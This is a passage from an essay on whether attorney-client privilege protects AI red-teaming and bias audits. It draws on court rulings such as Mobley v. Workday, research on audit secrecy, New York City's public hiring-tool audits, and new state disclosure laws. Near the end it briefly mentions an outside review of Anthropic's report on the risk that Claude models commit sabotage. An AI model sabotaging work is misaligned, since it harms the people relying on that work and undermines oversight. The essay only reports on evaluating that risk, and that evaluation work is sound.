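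The spreadsheet closely resembles a red-team log, and copyright is one of the authors' examples of a suitable legal purpose. The ruling doesn't contradict their advice, because OpenAI had followed so little of it. But it shows that an instruction from in-house counsel won't protect a log that otherwise looks like business testing. The court also refused to protect the whole of a Slack channel that OpenAI set up for legal advice, and assessed its messages individually.

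Courts have been more willing to protect prompts written for a lawsuit. Music publishers tested Claude before suing Anthropic, and the court treated their prompts and Claude's outputs as work product, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. That protection helps people preparing to sue more than it helps a company testing its own product.

The companies' best result so far is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. He and the other plaintiffs wanted Workday's bias-testing data, code and results. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked both sides for more briefing on the dispute (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that the data, code and results were all privileged.

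The plaintiffs had argued that involving a lawyer does not make technical work privileged. Beeler agreed that direction by lawyers was not enough, but found that Workday had shown more. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not given the material to any regulator. Workday had also restricted access to the people who needed it for legal advice. The data was more than bare facts because the lawyers' choices about what to test could reveal their thinking.

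Eichen and colleagues expected privilege to cover reports and communications but not the underlying facts. In *Mobley* it also covered the test data and code. The plaintiffs will have to do without the bias tests, which Favro notes in *AI Governance* had "probative value". They also could not get the customers' applicant data from Workday, because Beeler found they had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain it on demand. Some of the third parties they had subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday, so the right to discover the underlying facts was much less useful to them. Beeler did order Workday to produce government filings about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

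Workday also told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests' existence outside the lawsuit did not waive privilege. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* warns that Workday would probably lose the privilege if it told the court that its tests had found no bias. A company can apparently advertise its testing and withhold the results, as long as it does not use them as a defense.

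Rulings in the OpenAI litigation have differed on waiver of attorney-client privilege. In one order, the court found that OpenAI had waived privilege over its lawyers' communications about why it deleted datasets of pirated books, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. In February 2026, according to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*, a judge held that a company can deny wrongdoing without having to disclose its legal advice to the other side.

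*Mobley* is encouraging for lawyer-led testing, but it doesn't settle the question for red teaming. The ruling concerned statistical tests of a tool that matches applicants to jobs, where the lawyers' selection of data was easy to identify. In red teaming, the closest equivalent is probably the choice of objectives and prompts, so lawyers who want the same protection should make those choices themselves and record why. District Judge Rita Lin upheld the ruling in June 2026, according to Houston Harbaugh, but it does not bind other courts.

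### Can an automated assessment be privileged?

The ZwillGen Law Library stretches the privilege theory further by applying it to automated assessments. ZwillGen (2025) announced the library in July 2025 and promised "automated and privileged assessments" on the Luminos.AI platform. ZwillGen's AI team writes the forms, which cover subjects such as the EU AI Act and general-purpose chatbots, and a form can also run Luminos's bias tests. The software identifies low-risk systems before any legal review and flags the others for the customer's lawyers or ZwillGen. In *Announcing the ZwillGen Law Library*, Burt (2025) says there are too many AI systems for lawyers to review each one by hand. He adds that customers' legal and privacy staff can "assert legal privilege over every step in the process".

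They can certainly assert privilege, but whether they would win probably depends on how the form is used. If the form flags a risky system and a lawyer uses the answers to advise the company, it is much like any questionnaire a lawyer sends a client, and the privilege claim is reasonable.

The privilege claim is much weaker when the software clears a low-risk system by itself. An employee fills in a standard form, the platform runs standard tests, and no lawyer has to look at the result. ZwillGen could argue that its lawyers put their advice into the form when they wrote it, but the same form serves many companies, and the product is meant to make assessment routine. Eichen and colleagues warn that routine business testing is not privileged, and by that standard most of the automatic clearances probably aren't either. *Mobley* doesn't support privilege for them, because Workday won by showing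 that its lawyers had chosen the data for its own tests.

The platform could also make waiver more likely. ZwillGen describes it as a single place for lawyers, data scientists and vendors, whereas Eichen and colleagues want as few readers as possible. A customer could restrict access to the sensitive assessments, but would be wise to assume that a plaintiff's lawyer may one day read the low-risk ones.

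## Objections to audits the public cannot see

Attorney-client privilege keeps a company's test results from people who might sue it, but also from job applicants who want to know whether a tool treats them fairly and from researchers who could check the auditor's work.

### Judging the firm from outside

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies and then looked at auditors outside universities, including Luminos.Law and two other law firms. They could say little about what Luminos.Law's work had achieved, because the firm marketed much of it as "privileged and confidential". They found the RoBERTa audit, the bias calculator for New York's hiring law and some guidance on standards, but no evident effect on anyone's practice.

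Foxglove, a British nonprofit that takes technology companies and governments to court, fared much better. Birhane and colleagues credit it with reversing the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to grade A-levels. It also got the Home Office to stop sorting visa applications by algorithm and forced the government to disclose contracts for handling Covid-19 health data.

The comparison is a little unfair to Luminos.Law. Foxglove acts for people whom a system has harmed, so when it wins, a court or a ministry usually has to change something in public. If Luminos.Law persuades a bank to fix a lending model before launch, nobody outside the bank finds out. Birhane and colleagues worked from websites, published reports and news coverage, so they couldn't tell a quiet success from no effect. They also couldn't establish what Eticas and BABL AI had achieved, though these are consultancies,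 not law firms. Still, Luminos.Law is asking outsiders to trust its results when they have no basis for doing so.

The best reply is that companies test more candidly in private. Privilege also gives lawyers who fear liability a reason to allow audits, and there is some evidence that this fear stops audits altogether. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around the field, 56 of whom had worked on an audit, and interviewed leading figures. The auditors said their biggest obstacles were cost and companies that didn't want an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit firm Parity, said legal teams often believe they are safer not knowing how much their models discriminate. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said lawyers would not allow internal audits.

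A privileged audit doesn't give the company a reason to act on the results. In the same survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that a company never made, and 28 of 43 said they had no commitment from the company to fix problems by a set date. Most respondents (89%) agreed that companies do nothing about ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. A privileged audit removes that public pressure, although a worried general counsel may apply some pressure internally.

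Confidentiality is also common among auditors who are not lawyers. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several said that client agreements prevented them from sharing more. Yet 82% agreed in principle that auditors should publish results or at least some documentation. The auditors respondents most admired had all published their work, but respondents were unlikely to admire audits they had never seen.

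Luminos.Law worked on the public audits of FakeFinder and RoBERTa with IQT Labs, which wanted the results published. Readers can learn from those audits how the firm tests a model, but little about what the firm finds when a client sells a hiring or lending tool, or what the client does next.

### Audit or legal advice?

A lawyer owes loyalty to the client and must keep the client's secrets, but Leong and Rice ask for audits that are independent and transparent.

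How independent the firm is depends on the definition. Birhane and colleagues call an assessment independent if the assessors are separate from the team that built the system, and a hired law firm easily meets that standard. But they call any auditor under contract to the company "internal" and reserve "external" for people without one, such as journalists.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) makes the related complaint that many legislative proposals for algorithmic audits, including the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, focus on audits that the audited company commissions, pays for and controls. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) want the government to mandate audits by professional auditors instead, modeled on financial auditing.

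The problem is the lawyer's duty to the client, not just payment, since companies pay their financial auditors too. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to shield an accounting firm's working papers from the tax authorities. It reasoned that an independent auditor has a responsibility to the public, whereas a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate. A lawyer who finds that a hiring model rejects too many women can press the client to fix it. If the client refuses, the lawyer can resign but generally can't warn the women.

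Publishing the results would not make an auditor independent either. The hiring software company pymetrics paid for an audit that was published as a peer-reviewed paper, with several pymetrics employees among the authors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that many researchers signed an open letter objecting that pymetrics had marketed the audit as a "third-party audit".

One argument for calling the firm's work an "audit" comes from Goodman and Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022). They call a review an "assessment" if it measures a company against its own goals, and an "audit" if it measures the company against someone else's standards. The firm tests against discrimination law, so its work meets their definition of an audit.

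The client's claim to privilege depends on having bought legal advice. If a company told a judge that it wanted confidential advice but told its customers that its system had passed an independent audit, it would have to explain the inconsistency. It therefore seems better to call the service "legal advice" and use "audit" only for the testing within it. The client could still say publicly that its lawyers had tested the system, though the public has grounds to believe little more than that.

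### What breach investigators stopped writing down

Lawyers took charge of data breach investigations, largely because of privilege, some years before they began testing AI. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied the consequences in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. Early discussions suggested that people would drop out if they were recorded, so one author took notes while another took part in the conversation. They then sent their findings to the interviewees for correction.

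None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Many lawyers blamed the rulings against Capital One and Rutter's, which had made them doubt they could keep a report out of court.

When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it closely. Some removed the security recommendations because they feared that a client who carried out three of nine would look negligent if one of the other six could have stopped the next attack.

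The investigators thought this damaged security. Lawyers made mistakes when passing on technical advice. Months later, the client's IT staff had no document to check their progress against or to show a manager when asking for money. The worst-run companies were also among the least likely to get a report. Many lawyers answered that telling the client in person was enough, and some suspected that investigators padded their recommendations to sell more services.

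Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Interviews are better evidence that a practice occurs than of how much harm results.

Breach investigations are only partly comparable to AI testing, because they start after something has gone wrong and a lawsuit is likely, while most bias testing and red teaming comes earlier. AI testing is more like the security tests companies run before any breach, which courts seldom treat as privileged. The health insurer Premera failed to keep technology audits from 2013 and 2014 privileged because the court considered them a normal business function, even though the company had put its lawyers in charge of them. Luminos.Law's clients would want to be in the position of the restaurant chain Arby's, which did protect its communications with a consultant it had hired solely to help a lawyer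 decide whether the chain complied with payment card standards.

Most of the interviewees also doubted that the lack of privilege deterred companies from testing before a breach. They thought the benefits of better security far outweighed the small risk that a plaintiff would later use the results. This weakens the candor argument, but perhaps not by much. A company is likely to suffer from a breach of its own systems, whereas skipping a bias test mainly puts job applicants or borrowers at risk. Companies therefore have less reason of their own to test for bias, so legal protection may matter more.

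Weak protection also made reports less candid. Several lawyers said they toned down security assessments that a court might later see, and one never finalized a particularly alarming report. The firm's insistence on thorough records would avoid some of this if its clients trusted the privilege enough to follow the advice. Its data scientists also work beside the lawyers and can explain findings directly to the engineers. But Eichen and colleagues, like the breach lawyers, want as few people as possible to read the results. When dozens of employers use the same hiring tool, the others don't benefit from what one employer learns in private.

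The interviews also undermine the two-track scheme. Nearly all the lawyers said that parallel legal and business investigations were uncommon. Target ran two because the payment card companies required an independent one. A company that red-teams its own chatbot faces no such requirement and may well decide not to pay for a second team.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the records of a breach investigation whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about what happened. A similar rule for AI audits could protect the testers' notes and require the company to publish its AI system's error rates. Companies would then not need to hire a law firm just to keep the notes private.

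### Audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu use the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance and let a company claim credit without doing the work. Privilege seems to make this easier, since after *Mobley* a company can apparently advertise that it tests for bias and withhold the results.

The reply is that privilege also makes favorable results hard to use, because publishing them risks waiver. The company can advertise only that a test took place. A consultant's report that isn't privileged can be more useful for public relations. HireVue, which sells video interview software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings, and it required readers to accept a nondisclosure agreement to see the report.

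Publishing a severe audit in full may not change much either. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors released an 89-page report calling the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". The report was not binding, and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, said Facebook would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. Goodman and Tréhu credit the auditors with real independence but still see a risk of audit-washing, because there were no set standards and no means of enforcing the recommendations.

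Leong has written about this problem with two critics of surveillance technology, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the civil rights lawyer Albert Fox Cahn. Their chapter, "AI Audits: Who, When, How...Or Even If?", appeared in *Collaborative Intelligence* (2024), edited by Lane and Sethumadhavan. Most of it explains why audits belong in responsible governance and how to do them well. It also presents as serious the objections of civil rights advocates who doubt the whole idea of audits, partly because bad actors can exploit loose requirements to look compliant.

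The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to AI audits more generally. It argues that industry has led the development of audit-based accountability, that audits leave most of the work to those with the fewest resources, and that technical tests encourage people to think of bias as a software flaw that engineers can remove. Neither an honest privileged audit nor a public one would answer the last objection, because both test how well a system works, which is of limited use to someone who thinks it shouldn't have been built.

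### New York's public audits

New York City is a test case for whether publishing audits makes them better. Its law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and requires a new bias audit every year, with a summary posted online. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the search and the data, because the city kept no central list and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

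They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports came from only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The gap doesn't prove that many employers broke the law, because the law doesn't cover all such software and employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers theirs. Employers with bad results have an obvious reason to decide that their software isn't covered.

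The law requires an "impact ratio", a variant of the AIR that divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. One low ratio is weak evidence, since an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and some groups are small. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish one of 0.5 and still comply.

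Much of the data was poor. Auditors may use "test data" if an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell whether any of it came from the company that posted the audit.

Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far those people could change a group's selection rate:

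Lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Highest possible rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 40 in 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected them instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

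On this calculation, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recognize that this is close to a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants in race and sex, the share would fall to 28%. The audits therefore can't rule out discrimination, but neither figure shows that the tools discriminated.

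One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published case of that auditor failing a tool. When the researchers wrote, they knew of no enforcement action by the city.

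These audits are worse in several ways than the one the firm ran on FakeFinder, so publication doesn't guarantee quality. But Gerchick and colleagues could expose their faults because the summaries were public. FakeFinder's misleading ratio for South Asian faces also came to light because anyone can check the published figures. Only the client and its lawyers could catch a similar mistake in a privileged audit.

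### Rules that reward disclosure

Besides Local Law 144, which is a city ordinance, some state rules give companies a reason to reveal their testing. California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions in employment, in effect since October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or an employer's defense, including the testing's quality, scope and results and what the employer did in response. An employer can't get credit for good results while refusing to show them, so it has to choose between using the testing in its defense and keeping it privileged.

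Texas offers something similar for red teaming. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, can protect a company from liability for a violation it discovered through its own testing, including adversarial testing. To use that defense, the company would have to tell the state attorney general at least what it found and how it found it.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, also took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they can't meet the requirement by keeping the whole assessment with their lawyers.

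A company can sometimes use both private and public audits. The New York law does not stop an employer from testing a tool under privilege, fixing any problems it finds and then commissioning the public audit. Applicants would get a better tool, but the published record would make the first version look better than it was.

Unlike a privileged audit, an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models was made public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the review in 2025.

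An outside evaluator can check a company's assessment of its own system and still report to the public, at least if the company agrees. Anthropic probably risks less by agreeing than an employer would. METR mainly studies whether advanced models could become dangerous, and few people could sue over a finding that one might. An employer that let an evaluator publish its hiring tool's results by race would give rejected applicants the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* failed to get.
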